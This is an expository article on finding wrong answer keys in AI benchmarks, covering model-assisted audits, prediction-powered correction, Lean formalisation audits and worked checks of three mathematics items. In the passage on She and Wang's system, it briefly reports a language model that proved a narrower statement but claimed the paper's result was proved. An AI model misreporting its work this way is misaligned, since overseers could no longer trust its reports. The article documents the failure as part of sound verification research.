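Hiding the original answer removes one source of shared error, because a reviewer who sees it first may look for reasons to accept it. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, re-examined MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. GPT-4 had helped produce its answer keys. Five runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculated each score from the notes alone, and a new answer counted only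 if at least four runs agreed on it.

### Searching for faults

Some audits look for the items most likely to be faulty instead of drawing a random sample. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave the questions from fifteen older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. One question begins "You had 14 bags with equal number of cookies" and asks how many bags of cookies there are, but its answer key was 2.

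This saves a lot of reading, but it misses faulty questions where all the models agree with the key. Vendrow and colleagues therefore treat their counts as a lower bound. Another team later confirmed this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by finding 16 invalid questions that the earlier revision had missed.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used the pattern of right and wrong answers across dozens of models to look for faulty questions. Models that do well on the rest of a benchmark should also do better on any sound question in it. For each question, the team calculated how strongly success on it correlates with success on the others. If the correlation is low or negative, the question may have a wrong answer key, ambiguous wording or a faulty grading program. For one GSM8K question that asks for a price in dollars,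 the grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so models that wrote the price in the same format as the question were marked wrong.

Experts examined the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks and found faults in up to 84 percent of them. The method worked better with more models. It also worked better with more varied models, because those with similar training tend to fail on the same questions, which can hide a fault. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

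*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* starts from the same idea and fits two curves to each item's results. In the first, a sufficiently strong model always matches the answer key, and in the second, it never does. If the second curve fits better, the key is probably wrong. Of the 200 items that ranked highest on this test, 95 percent had a wrong key, according to labels that GPT-5.4 assigned based on the verdicts of several strong models.

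The method flagged 874 of about 19,200 items, and 81 percent of these had either a wrong key or no single best answer. The same was true of 3 percent of the roughly 18,300 items it did not flag. That makes about 710 problem items among the flagged items and some 550 among the rest, so the method missed roughly two in five of these, even though the items it ranked highest were nearly always faulty. The fit also left out 1,685 items on which all the generative models gave the same answer. These would include any item whose wrong key matched every model's answer.

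The method could also flag sound items in LiveMathematicianBench. Gemini-3.1-pro-preview scored 17.6 percent on the meta-option items, below the 20 percent expected from guessing among five options. If better models choose the weaker true statement more often, a sound item will look like one with a wrong key.

#### Why a search gives no error rate

If experts find that 42 of the 50 most suspicious items in a set of 1,000 are faulty, the error rate for the set is at least 4.2 percent. The other 950 items could contain no faults or several hundred. The 84 percent fault rate among the 50 reflects how well the search ranked the items, and it should fall as the experts work further down the list.

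Physicians checked 50 MedCalc-Bench cases from the top of a list ranked by how far the recalculated answer differed from the original key. They worked on most of the cases without seeing either answer, and agreed with 20 percent of the original keys and 74 percent of the recalculated ones. This is good evidence that the recalculated answers are better where the two differ most, but it does not show that 80 percent of the benchmark's keys are wrong, because the 50 cases were not chosen to represent the rest. Ye and colleagues separately estimate that at least 27 percent of the test keys are wrong or impossible to calculate. That estimate covers the whole test set but relies on models' judgement, and the physicians disagreed with the models' answers in about a quarter of the cases they checked.

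A search for faulty items is more informative when it includes a control group. Alt and colleagues also had linguists read sentences that most models got right, which showed that the 50 percent error rate among hard sentences does not hold for easy ones. Checking a random sample of the items that the search did not select would also make it possible to estimate the error rate for the whole set.

### Combining model labels with a human sample

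A builder can have a model check every item and people check a random sample of the same items. Prediction-powered inference is a way of combining the two. In the version called PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares with the Rogan–Gladen correction, the estimate is:

error rate = h + λ × (M − m)

Here h is the error rate people found in the sample, m is the rate based on the model's labels for those same items, and M is the rate based on its labels for the whole set. The number λ, usually between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the model's labels get.

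Suppose a model flags 12 percent of 1,000 items as faulty. People check a random 100 of the items and find 6 faulty. Among those 100, the model had flagged five of the six faulty items and eight sound ones, 13 in all. Because the model flagged a slightly larger share of the sample than of the whole set, the human figure of 6 percent is probably a little high. With λ = 1, the estimate would be 6 + (12 − 13), or 5 percent.

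That gives the model too much weight. It raises so many false alarms that the difference between the human and model labels varies more from item to item than the human labels alone, so the margin of error would be wider than if the builder had ignored the model. The best λ depends on how strongly the two sets of labels are correlated. Here it is about 0.37, which gives an estimate of 5.6 percent. The 100 human reviews are then about as informative as 140 would be without the model.

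If the model caught 95 percent of the faults and raised false alarms on only 1 percent of sound items, the 100 reviews would give an estimate about as precise as 500 reviews without the model. A poor model adds little precision, but it does not bias the estimate if λ is suitable and the random sample is reasonably large. This lack of bias is the main advantage over using the model's own estimate of the fault rate, which would have been 12 percent in the example.

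The method needs enough human labels to estimate how the two sets of labels vary together. Ten items from one category, with no faults among them, are too few. The method also treats the human labels as correct. If people catch only 60 percent of the faults and raise no false alarms, correcting the 5.6 percent means dividing it by 0.6, which gives 9.4 percent.

For a benchmark that grows every month, the choice between the two corrections depends on whether new faults are as easy to recognise as the old ones. If they are, a builder can use the Rogan–Gladen correction, measuring the model's detection and false-alarm rates once and reusing them. Prediction-powered inference requires people to check a new sample from each batch, but it remains valid when the faults change.

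## Faithful to the source or true: quality control and full verification

A reviewer who catches every difference between an item and its source can still pass an item with a wrong key, because the source itself can be wrong. One problem in ProverBench, a set of theorems for AI models to prove, concerns the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. It sets u = y − 2x and gives the general solution as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, point out that x and u are swapped, so the left side should be u + x√3. For the solution x = 1, y = 4, u is 2, so the correct expression gives 2 + √3, while the published one gives 1 + 2√3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. The error was in the original wording, so comparing a later version with the original would not reveal it.

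Such a comparison tests whether an item is faithful to its source. An item is valid only if a solver who reasons correctly earns the point, which also depends on whether the source is true and on facts about the wrong options that the source may not mention.

### What a valid item depends on

An item like those in LiveMathematicianBench is valid if six premises hold.

| Premise | Does comparing the item with its source settle it? | What else it may take |
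|---|---|---|
| The source theorem is true | No | A check of the proof, or an independent proof |
| The extracted theorem keeps every hypothesis | Mostly | Knowledge of conventions that the paper leaves unstated |
| The question states every hypothesis | Mostly | The same knowledge, and a rule about what solvers should already know |
| The key follows from the theorem | Usually | A short deduction, if the key rewords the theorem |
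| Every distractor is false, or true but weaker than the key | Usually for the weaker option, often not for the false ones | A counterexample or disproof for each false option |
| No other option is as good as the key | Only if the reader knows which options are true | A comparison of the key with every true option |

The second and third premises require more than copying, because a printed theorem does not always contain all its hypotheses. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) translates the main theorems of 50 papers from this leading journal into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Some of the papers omitted the condition that a set must be measurable (have a well-defined size). Others left open which of several standard definitions they were using for the Fourier transform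 or for a solution to a differential equation. Experts in the field fill in such details without noticing. An extracted theorem can therefore match the paper word for word and still lack a hypothesis, and a reviewer from another field would not notice the omission.

The fourth premise is the easiest to check. He et al. tell the model to build the key around one decisive feature of the theorem's conclusion, such as a sharp bound, and not to repeat the theorem verbatim. The reviewer then has to confirm a small deduction, and the source contains everything needed to do so.

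The fifth premise is harder because a distractor can go beyond anything the source considers, and may even be proved later. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical results. One is that finding the point of a high-dimensional grid closest to a given target is hard even approximately, to within a factor of n^(1/400), where n measures the size of the problem. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reports that within six weeks another researcher, Song, had raised the exponent from 1/400 to any number below 1/8. Suppose a pipeline had built an item from the first result, with a distractor that raised the exponent to 1/200. A reviewer in August would have found no proof of that distractor and might well have called it false. Song's theorem implies that the distractor was true, so the key was never the strongest true statement.

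The sixth premise can fail even when every option is correctly labelled true or false. Suppose the divisibility item included the option "24 divides n³ − n for every odd n". This is true because n − 1 and n + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so their product is a multiple of 8, and one of n − 1, n and n + 1 is a multiple of 3. The option gives more information than the key about odd numbers but none about even ones, so neither is stronger and the question has no single best answer.

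### What He and colleagues claim for their reviews

He and colleagues call their reviews "benchmark quality control" and acknowledge that they did not independently verify every claim in the source papers because of the breadth and depth of the mathematics. In their worked example, they argue that the distractors are false while "taking the original theorem as the ground truth".

There is good reason not to verify every source theorem. The 177 theorems come from separate papers in fields as far apart as knot theory, set theory and the equations of plasma physics. Few people could check proofs in more than one or two of these fields, and a specialist can take weeks to check a single long proof carefully. By the time anyone had finished all 177, newer models would have trained on the papers. A team that used only theorems it could verify would also have to stick to a few fields or to easy results,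 which would defeat the purpose of the benchmark.

The breadth of the mathematics is a less convincing reason for verifying none of the theorems, or at least for reporting no such check. Specialists could have checked a random sample of 20. But even if all 20 were true, up to about 14 percent of the source theorems could still be false, so the check would have established little.

A bigger problem is that this reason covers only the source papers, and no source paper claims that the three distractors are false. The benchmark's builders make that claim. They write that prompt design and human validation ensure that "all distractors are demonstrably false", and that this guarantees the questions are valid. Assuming that the theorem is true does not establish that the distractors are false, as the example with the exponents shows.

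Some ways to reduce the risk take less work. When Browning and colleagues could not tell what a theorem was meant to say, they asked its authors, and they thank twelve mathematicians for answering. An author could often also say whether a strengthened version of the theorem is false, open or already proved, and asking about all 177 papers would take 177 emails.

Another approach is to select papers that are less likely to be wrong. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, a platform that builds several benchmarks from recent arXiv papers. Its original pipeline used a model with internet access to check that a paper's authors had published other work in the area, because papers by non-experts are more likely to contain errors. It also dropped papers whose authors disclosed using AI in their research. Such filters lower the expected number of false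 theorems, but measuring the reduction requires checking some proofs. They also exclude sound work by newcomers.

MathArena's human review also checks fidelity and wording. A monthly edition of its final-answer benchmark costs about $100 in model calls and takes one day of a reviewer's time. The August 2026 edition had 57 questions, so an eight-hour day leaves about eight minutes for each, and less once rejected candidates are counted. That is enough time to compare a question with its source passages, but far too little to check a research proof. Dekoninck and colleagues review the questions again after models have answered them, because the answers sometimes reveal ambiguities that the first review missed.

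For Apex, an older set of hard competition problems, they checked the human solutions as well as the questions. At a late stage the set had 24 problems, all chosen because the best models failed them, and the extra checking removed half. They describe the work as very time-consuming, even though solutions to competition problems are short compared with research papers.

### How far to trust a published theorem

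LiveMathematicianBench came out at most about five months after its source papers, so few of them can have passed peer review by then.

Peer review would also have helped less than outsiders tend to assume. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians come to accept proofs, collects the evidence. The mathematician Nathanson wrote that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. In interviews, editors of leading journals said that they judge a paper's importance first, and that the later check of correctness is slow and guarantees nothing. The American Mathematical Society's guidelines make the author primarily responsible for correctness.

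Refereeing can work very well, as it did in 1993, when a referee's questions exposed a gap in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But that proof received unusually close scrutiny. Vladimir Voevodsky, a celebrated mathematician, discovered years after publication that a key lemma in one of his papers was wrong. He concluded that such errors go unnoticed because hardly anyone checks a trusted author's technical arguments in detail.

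Measured error rates are scarce. Fukui cites a study by Grear, which found that published mathematics is not notably more free of errors than published work in other fields, although its journals print very few corrections. Counting published corrections would therefore greatly underestimate the number of errors.

The *Annals of Mathematics* project comes closer to a measurement. Browning and colleagues had AI models audit their 50 formal statements, which turned up seven papers whose main theorem was false as printed because an assumption was missing. Human reviewers had already found slips in two others, for a total of nine papers in 50, or 18 percent. Nearly all the slips are trivial. One theorem bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ, which fails when ℓ = 1 because the logarithm is zero. Another, about polynomials of degree n, is false for n = 2. A third holds only if a certain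 set is nonempty.

Experts would easily repair these statements, and the repaired theorems have held up well. By 2 October 2026, AI systems had produced machine-checked proofs of 40 of the 50. The 18 percent figure is not an error rate for mathematics in general. The team started with the theorems that were easiest to state in Lean, and the *Annals* is one of the most selective journals in the field, so ordinary preprints may well contain more serious errors.

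Even a trivial error in a printed theorem can spoil a multiple-choice item. One way He and colleagues write a weaker distractor is to restrict the theorem to a smaller range of cases. If the printed theorem covers every n but fails at n = 2, and the distractor covers only n ≥ 3, then the key is false and the distractor is the strongest true statement, so a model that notices the exception and picks the distractor is marked wrong.

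#### False theorems and faulty proofs

An error in a paper does not always make its theorem false. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) presents a system of AI agents that translates a statistics paper's theorems and its own proofs of them into Lean and checks them step by step. She and Wang tested it on three published papers whose authors had later issued corrections, without showing the agents the corrections. The system found the known error in all three, as well as further problems that She and Wang confirmed by hand. Two of the corrections repair the proof of a true theorem, and the third changes a false statement.

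A short paper they wrote as a test shows the difference. It contains a lemma that the sample variance of a set of observations is at most the average of their squares. This is false for 1 and −1, whose sample variance is 2 and average square is 1. The next result is that the sample variance is at most 2 if all observations lie between −1 and 1. Its proof relies on the false lemma, but the result is true. A benchmark item built from the lemma would have a wrong key, while one built from the second result would be fine.

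For this reason, the share of papers with an error somewhere in a proof overstates the share of wrong keys. The three papers cannot provide either rate, because She and Wang chose them for their known errors. They do show how long an error can last. In a paper on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a simulation method, the authors called one result a direct consequence of a theorem, but a condition of that theorem fails for part of the range that the result covers. They published their correction seven years later.

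A hardness filter would probably raise the share of false theorems in a benchmark less than the share of badly copied ones. A model may reject a garbled statement, but it will often accept a false theorem that also convinced its authors. Suppose 2 percent of the theorems are false, and the filter keeps only the items the model gets wrong. If the model picks a true key 70 percent of the time and a false one 60 percent of the time, the share of false theorems rises only to 2.6 percent. If it picks a false key just 10 percent of the time, the share rises to 5.8 percent.

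### What a review by specialists delivers

OpenAI's ten results are a useful case because many people had a reason to look for errors. An internal model produced the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then wrote formal versions in Lean. Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 human assessments of the manuscripts, which have one chapter per result. Chapter 5 has three assessments, chapters 4, 6 and 9 have one each, and the other six have two each.

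None of the assessments lists an outstanding confirmed error in a main result, but most cover only part of a proof. A reviewer of chapter 1, for instance, confirmed a central constant (about 0.604) by recalculating it, but did not rederive all the estimates that lead to the theorem. For chapter 8, one reviewer asked for minor changes, while the other found several passages too compressed to check and asked for major ones. Sienicki and Sienicki class that chapter as incompletely verified, a label they keep separate from an unresolved gap and from a confirmed error.

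A benchmark builder who wanted full verification would face the same problem. Saying that a specialist has reviewed a theorem means little unless the specialist also reports which steps they checked.

An early reviewer mistakenly objected that a condition in chapter 6 had the wrong sign. The condition concerned the probability that an event fails, which the manuscript marked with a bar over the symbol. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the reviewer saw the probability that the event succeeds. The reviewer could even have given a counterexample, but only to a formula that was not in the manuscript, and withdrew the objection. A pipeline that reads PDFs could lose the same bar and turn a true theorem into a false item. LiveMathematicianBench avoids this particular risk by working from the authors' typesetting files.

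Independent research can confirm a result without anyone reading the original proof, provided it covers the same statement. Song's stronger theorem implies the one OpenAI announced. The evidence for chapter 4 is less complete. OpenAI refuted a conjecture by Alain Connes with an infinite family of groups, and Zhou independently refuted it with a single pair of groups. An item asking whether the conjecture is true would now have a well-supported answer key, but an item about the infinite family would still depend on OpenAI's proof.

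### What a machine-checked proof settles

Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the previous ones. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions it uses. This removes nearly all doubt about the reasoning, which no referee can do. But the kernel does not check whether the formal statement, with all its definitions, means the same as the benchmark question.

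A statement can be true without being faithful to its source, and the difference can go unnoticed. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and volunteers have translated many of them into Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that an AI system called Aristotle proved number 124, but the formal version was weaker than the problem Erdős intended. People noticed the mistake only because the proof was suspiciously easy.

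A formal theorem can even have a correct proof that derives nothing. *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026) includes an audit comparing its theorems with the textbook versions. The audit lists 20 that prove less than the textbook claim, and in 11 of these the conclusion is already part of a definition. This is like defining a fair price as one that satisfies a certain formula and then proving that every fair price satisfies it. The library labels these cases and excludes them from its count of proved results.

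Careful experts make such mistakes too. Browning and colleagues spent ten months writing their 50 statements by hand, and mathematicians with Lean experience reviewed each one in depth. The AI audit still found mistakes in 11 of them (22 percent), all of which the team fixed before release. This is the clearest evidence available on how reliably people can compare a research theorem with a version of it in another form. It is not a direct estimate for LiveMathematicianBench, whose reviewers compared English with English, because a formal statement has to spell out every edge case and so offers more opportunities for error.

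The same pattern appears in FormalConjectures, a collection of mostly open problems. By October 2026 it contained 3,604 formal statements, and its maintainers had merged 511 corrections.

#### Testing the formal statement

*OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems with 200 formal statements, tested the statements by filling in answers and running automatic attempts to prove or refute them. For solved yes-or-no problems, it tried both the right answer and the wrong one, because an easy proof of the wrong answer would have exposed a faulty statement. None of the attempts succeeded, which rules out only faults that a simple automatic search can exploit. *OpenFrontiers* also obtained full proofs for 50 of the solved problems. These are better evidence, because a formal statement with a serious fault often can't be proved at all.

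In She and Wang's system, one agent writes the formal statement and another compares it with the paper before any agent tries to prove it. The system then stores a digital fingerprint of the statement, so that nobody can make the proof easier by changing the statement unnoticed. When She and Wang gave the same language model the papers and Lean without these rules, it sometimes proved a narrower statement and reported the paper's result as proved. Even with the rules, the final report calls for a person to compare each formal statement with the printed one, and lists any results from other papers that the proof assumes.

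Checking that a formal statement means what it should is easiest when other people wrote it long before the proof existed. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, appeared on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. The statement it proves was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Fukui describes how volunteers rebuilt the proof, used two separate tools to compare its statement with Mathlib's, and ran the proof through several independent checking programs. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified it within a day. A theorem from a new preprint has no such existing statement, so someone has to write one and someone else has to check it.

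### The audit of five Lean benchmarks

Benchmarks written in Lean have perfect proof checking but imperfect problem statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five of these benchmarks. Because other teams have copied and edited them, the audit covers 13 versions with 10,318 problems in all.

| Benchmark | Versions | Problems | Findings | Certified faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 2 | 5,985 | 3,463 | 147 |
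| miniF2F | 7 | 3,166 | 773 | 36 |
| ProofNet | 2 | 742 | 149 | 6 |
| ProverBench | 1 | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 1 | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 |

Most of the 4,833 findings are suspected errors, reported by programs that look for known traps in Lean. For example, Lean defines any number divided by zero as zero, and subtraction between natural numbers stops at zero, so that 2 − 3 = 0. A problem that contains a − b may therefore mean something different in Lean from what its author intended. When a program finds such an expression, it tries to prove that the dangerous case cannot occur, and reports the problem if it cannot. Many of these reports are false alarms, in which the expression is safe but the program failed to prove it.

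The 398 certified faults are much firmer, because each comes with evidence that a computer can check. The evidence may be a set of numbers for which the supposed theorem is false, or a proof that its assumptions contradict each other. Half of the faults, 199, arise because ProverBench files introduce an assumption as an axiom, which a model could then cite instead of proving anything. Another 79 are certified by counterexamples.

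Neither total is an error rate, because the audit counts the same problem again in every version that contains it, and one problem can produce several findings. Two versions of miniF2F have identical numbers of every kind of finding, probably because their files are nearly the same. In the main version of FormalMath, the 141 certified faults affect at most 2.5 percent of the 5,560 problems. The true share of faulty problems could be far higher, because these programs cannot check whether a formal statement matches the original question.

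To find mismatches of that kind, Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave language models 92 problems, many with known errors. GPT-5.2 found 91 percent of the errors, but only 24 percent of its reports were right. It did worst on errors in the original problem statements, and second worst on errors in translating a problem's assumptions or conclusion into Lean.

#### Unfaithful but true

Human judgements of fidelity can also be wrong, as in the first example in the audit. A textbook exercise asks for a proof about linear maps on a finite-dimensional vector space, and the Lean version leaves out "finite-dimensional". Ammanamanchi and colleagues state that the theorem needs this condition, but it holds for every vector space. The proof must show that some subspace meets the map's null space only at zero and has the same image as the whole space. Any complement of the null space works, and the axiom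 of choice, which Lean accepts, guarantees that one exists. The Lean version is unfaithful to the exercise, but it is true and slightly more general, so a model that proves it has done at least as much as the exercise requires.

This is the reverse of the ProverBench equation, where the original was false. An audit that records only whether two statements match would pass that false equation and would also reject the theorem, even though it is true.

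#### Effects on scores

Faults in the statements lowered some scores and raised others. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran two models on 20 problems with certified faults, all impossible to prove as written. Neither model solved any. After the team corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. In other cases the formal version was easier than the original, and repairing it lowered the models' scores. The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score is not evidence that the statements are sound.

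#### Could LiveMathematicianBench use Lean?

A complete formal check of one ordinary five-option item would need five proofs: one of the theorem, one deriving the weaker option from it, and three disproving the false options. The source paper contains only the proof of the theorem, and Lean can check the disproofs only if a person or a model finds them.

Finding and writing such proofs is quickly becoming easier. Fukui notes that in September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its model Claude had written largely by itself in 11 days. Checking simple material is also fairly quick and cheap. She and Wang report that their system checked a test paper with six elementary results in 82 minutes for about $15.

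The larger obstacle for research mathematics is that Lean's library, Mathlib, still lacks many of the definitions needed to state recent theorems. Browning and colleagues rated all 207 papers that the *Annals* published from 2020 to mid-2026. They judged that Mathlib already had every definition needed to state 40 of the main theorems, and that for another 30, writing the definitions would itself be a major research project.

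## Three published questions checked by hand

The appendix to the LiveMathematicianBench paper prints thirteen items in full, one for each logical category, with their source theorems and proof sketches. Three of them have faults. Example 13 uses a theorem from 1976, Example 6 treats a true option as false, and Example 9 has a false statement as its keyed answer. The checks below are new and rely on the printed items, the source papers and calculations that a reader can repeat.

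### Example 13: an old theorem in a new paper

A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. In the complete graph Kₙ, all n points are joined to each other. If you colour every line of K₆ red or blue, you always get a triangle whose three lines have the same colour, but you can colour K₅ without getting one. R(k) is the smallest n such that every such colouring of Kₙ contains a K_k in a single colour, so R(3) = 6.

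K₆ forces a one-colour triangle, but it also contains K₄. The theorem behind Example 13 implies that some graph forces a one-colour triangle without containing K₄. In general, for every k ≥ 2 there is a graph without K_k in which every colouring produces a one-colour K_(k−1).

The pipeline took this theorem from *Graphs with asymmetric Ramsey properties* (Mendonça, Miralaei and Mota, 2025), where it is Theorem 1.1, headed "Nešetřil & Rödl, 1976". The paper's own result is Theorem 1.2. For k = 4, where R(4) = 18, Theorem 1.2 gives a graph that can be coloured without a one-colour K₄, although every colouring contains a red K₁₇ or a blue triangle. *A note on hypergraphs with asymmetric Ramsey properties* (Sviridenkov, 2026) extends Theorem 1.2 and credits it to Mendonça and colleagues, which confirms that it was the new result.

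Both theorems are in the introduction and are marked in the standard way. He and colleagues describe how the program ranks different kinds of blocks, but not how it chooses between two of the same kind. The program seems to have taken the first theorem.

The item is mathematically sound. Its key is the meta-option, which is correct only if one listed option is true and a stronger result can be proved. Option C says that for every k some graph forces a one-colour K_(k−1). This follows from Ramsey's theorem of 1930, and the 1976 theorem is a stronger result.

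The other three options all fail at k = 3:

- Options B and D each claim that some graph without triangles always gives either a blue line or a red complete graph (K₃ in B, K₅ in D). Colour every line red. There is no blue line, and a graph without triangles contains neither K₃ nor K₅.
- Option E claims that some graph can be coloured without a one-colour triangle, although every colouring contains a red K₅ or a blue triangle. A red K₅ contains red triangles, so the two halves contradict each other.

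The claim of freshness fails because the facts needed to answer the question date from 1930 and 1976. The wording is new, so no model can have memorised it, but the source paper's publication date offers little protection against contamination.

The mix-up also affects the distractors and the hint. The expression R(k) − 1 appears in options D and E but not in the 1976 theorem. Option E is false but almost identical to Theorem 1.2, with K_k in place of K_(k−1). The proof sketch is also for Theorem 1.2, so a model that receives it as a hint might well choose option E.

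The theorem fidelity criterion should have caught this, provided it covers the choice of theorem as well as the wording. A reviewer can read the heading in a few seconds, and a program could flag any theorem whose heading contains a name or a year.

A reviewer checking that the question is self-contained should also have noticed that it defines its arrow notation for a single graph but not for the pairs of graphs in options B, D and E. A specialist would infer the missing definition without thinking.

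### Example 6: a distractor that repeats the theorem

He and colleagues use Example 6, an item about cubic fields, to show that their distractors are false. Every cubic field has a discriminant, a positive or negative whole number that roughly measures its size, and a class number, which measures how badly unique factorisation into primes fails in it. Several cubic fields can share a discriminant, and four have discriminant −3299.

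The theorem comes from Kala and Prakash (2026), in *There are consecutive cubic fields with large class numbers*. Fix a sign for the discriminants, a length k and a bound H. The theorem says that there are many starting points d for which the run d + 1, d + 2, …, d + k has two properties:

1. Every cubic field whose discriminant lies in the run (after adjusting for the sign) has a class number above H.
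2. At least k/2 cubic fields have their discriminants in the run.

"Many" means at least cX^(1−κ−ε) starting points up to X, once X is large enough. Here κ is about 0.3193, ε is any fixed positive number, and c is a positive constant that depends on the other choices.

The keyed answer is again the meta-option. Option C leaves out the second property, so it is weaker but true. The builders label B, D and E false.

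#### Option D

Option D replaces "at least k/2" with "at least (k + 1)/2". The number of fields is a whole number, so when k = 5, at least 2.5 fields and at least 3 fields mean the same thing. The same is true for every odd k, so option D is equivalent to the theorem in those cases.

For even k, the number of fields in option D is one higher than in the theorem. He et al. reject this option because the bound comes from an explicit construction and a larger bound "cannot be achieved". But a construction that produces k/2 fields does not rule out another that produces more.

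The source paper's formulas give more. On average, a positive whole number is the discriminant of 1/(12ζ(3)) cubic fields, or about 1/14.4, where ζ(3) ≈ 1.202. (For negative discriminants, the average is three times as high.) The construction assigns n primes to each position in the run and makes the number there divisible by their squares. If the primes satisfy a condition on remainders, each prime doubles the average.

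With five primes, the average is at least about 32/14.4, or 2.2 fields per position. The paper's counting argument then guarantees that many runs contain at least half the average number of fields for a run, which is more than k. This is enough for option D at every k. The extra primes also raise the class numbers, so the first property still holds.

Option D is therefore true, and provable by the source's own method. Adding primes raises the bound without limit, so no statement of this form is the strongest.

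Working through the proof also exposes two gaps in the source that comparing it with the item would not. When Kala and Prakash convert a density into a number of fields, they leave out the factor 1/14.4. They also derive the condition on remainders from a fact about fields that already exist, but they should have built it into the choice of primes. As written, the construction can use 5 together with 13, and then no cubic field has a discriminant of the required form. Choosing the primes more carefully and using enough of them repairs both gaps, so the theorem still holds.

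#### Options B and E

Option B counts discriminants instead of fields. He and colleagues argue that since fields can share a discriminant, it is "not realistic" for the smaller count to have the same lower bound. This is a judgment of plausibility, and it is wrong for short runs. When k is 1 or 2, both versions require a count of at least one, and a run contains a cubic discriminant exactly when at least one cubic field has its discriminant in that run.

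Option B can be proved false for longer runs. The known description of cubic discriminants implies that they can leave only the remainders 1, 4, 5, 8, 9, 12 and 13 when divided by 16. Sixteen consecutive numbers therefore include at most seven discriminants, while option B requires eight. With the minus sign the remainders change, but there are still seven. The builders were right to call B false as a general claim, but the reason they gave did not prove it.

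Option E removes the ε from the exponent. In the source paper, that ε comes from a bound Chan and Koymans proved on how many cubic fields can share a discriminant, but the builders attribute it to deep conjectures.

Option E is true if three standard conjectures about elliptic curves hold. Assuming these conjectures, Kala and Prakash show that there are at least cX^(3/4−ε) starting points. Option E requires only cX^(1−κ), where 1 − κ is about 0.681, so their result is stronger when ε is below 0.069. Disproving option E would therefore also disprove at least one of the conjectures.

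A solver could hardly work this out from the question. It isn't self-contained, because it describes κ only as "the fixed constant appearing in the exponent below" and never gives its value.

#### What is left of the key

Of the three options labelled false, one is false, one is true, and one is true if standard conjectures hold. The keyed answer is that one of the remaining options is correct but a stronger result can be proven. If "one" means exactly one, this answer is false, because C and D are both true. If it means at least one, the answer is true, but only because the bound in D can be raised further, which the builders thought impossible. A solver who takes k to be odd and recognises the published theorem in option D has good reason to choose it, but would be marked wrong.

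Answer uniqueness and distractor quality both cover this fault. Trying k = 1 in option D takes less than a minute and requires no number theory. Working out the remainders for option B might take a specialist ten minutes. No reviewer could have shown that option E is false, so replacing it was sensible.

### Example 9: a key that fails for the simplest knot

A knot is a closed loop in space. The simplest is an unknotted loop, and the next simplest is the trefoil, an overhand knot with its ends joined. You can press a knot close to a surface and draw it there, marking each crossing, where one strand passes over another. The task in Example 9 is to find the strongest lower bound on c, the smallest number of crossings in any such drawing on a given closed surface.

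The bound uses two other numbers. The tunnel number t is the smallest number of arcs that must be attached to the knot to make the space around it a solid body with handles. It is 0 for the plain loop and 1 for the trefoil. The Heegaard deficiency d depends only on the surface, which divides space into two pieces. It is the sum of the two pieces' complexities minus the number of holes in the surface. For a sphere, d is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, and for an ordinary torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, it is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

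In the answer key, c is at least 2(t − d) + 1 for every knot. This is false for the plain loop on a sphere, where c, t and d are all 0, because the inequality would require 0 to be at least 1.

The table shows the minimum number of crossings under each option in three cases. An option fails in any case where its number is higher than the true number, which is given in the column heading.

| Option | Claimed minimum | Plain loop on a sphere (true value 0) | Trefoil on a sphere (true value 3) | Trefoil on a torus (true value 0) |
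|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the key | 2(t − d) + 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2(t − d + 1) + 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 2(t − d) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 2t − d + 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| E | 2(t − d) + 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The plain loop on a sphere eliminates every option except C. The trefoil satisfies the key on a sphere, with equality, but not on a torus, because it can wind around the torus without crossing itself. The key would therefore still be wrong if the question excluded the plain loop.

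Option C is true for every knot. If t is greater than d, the corrected theorem guarantees at least one more crossing than C's minimum. Otherwise, C's minimum is zero or less, which always holds. C is therefore the right answer, but a model that chooses it loses the point.

#### Where the slip began

The source is Ozawa (2026), *Crossing Numbers of Knots on Closed Surfaces*. Its first version, from February 2026, states the inequality for "every knot" and has no convention that excludes drawings without crossings. The pipeline copied the theorem correctly, so the slip is in the source.

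The proof goes wrong at its first step, the claim that (c − 1)/2 is at least as large as a certain count of crossings. When c is 0, the left side is −1/2, and a count cannot be negative. The argument for this step begins by choosing a crossing, which a drawing without crossings does not have.

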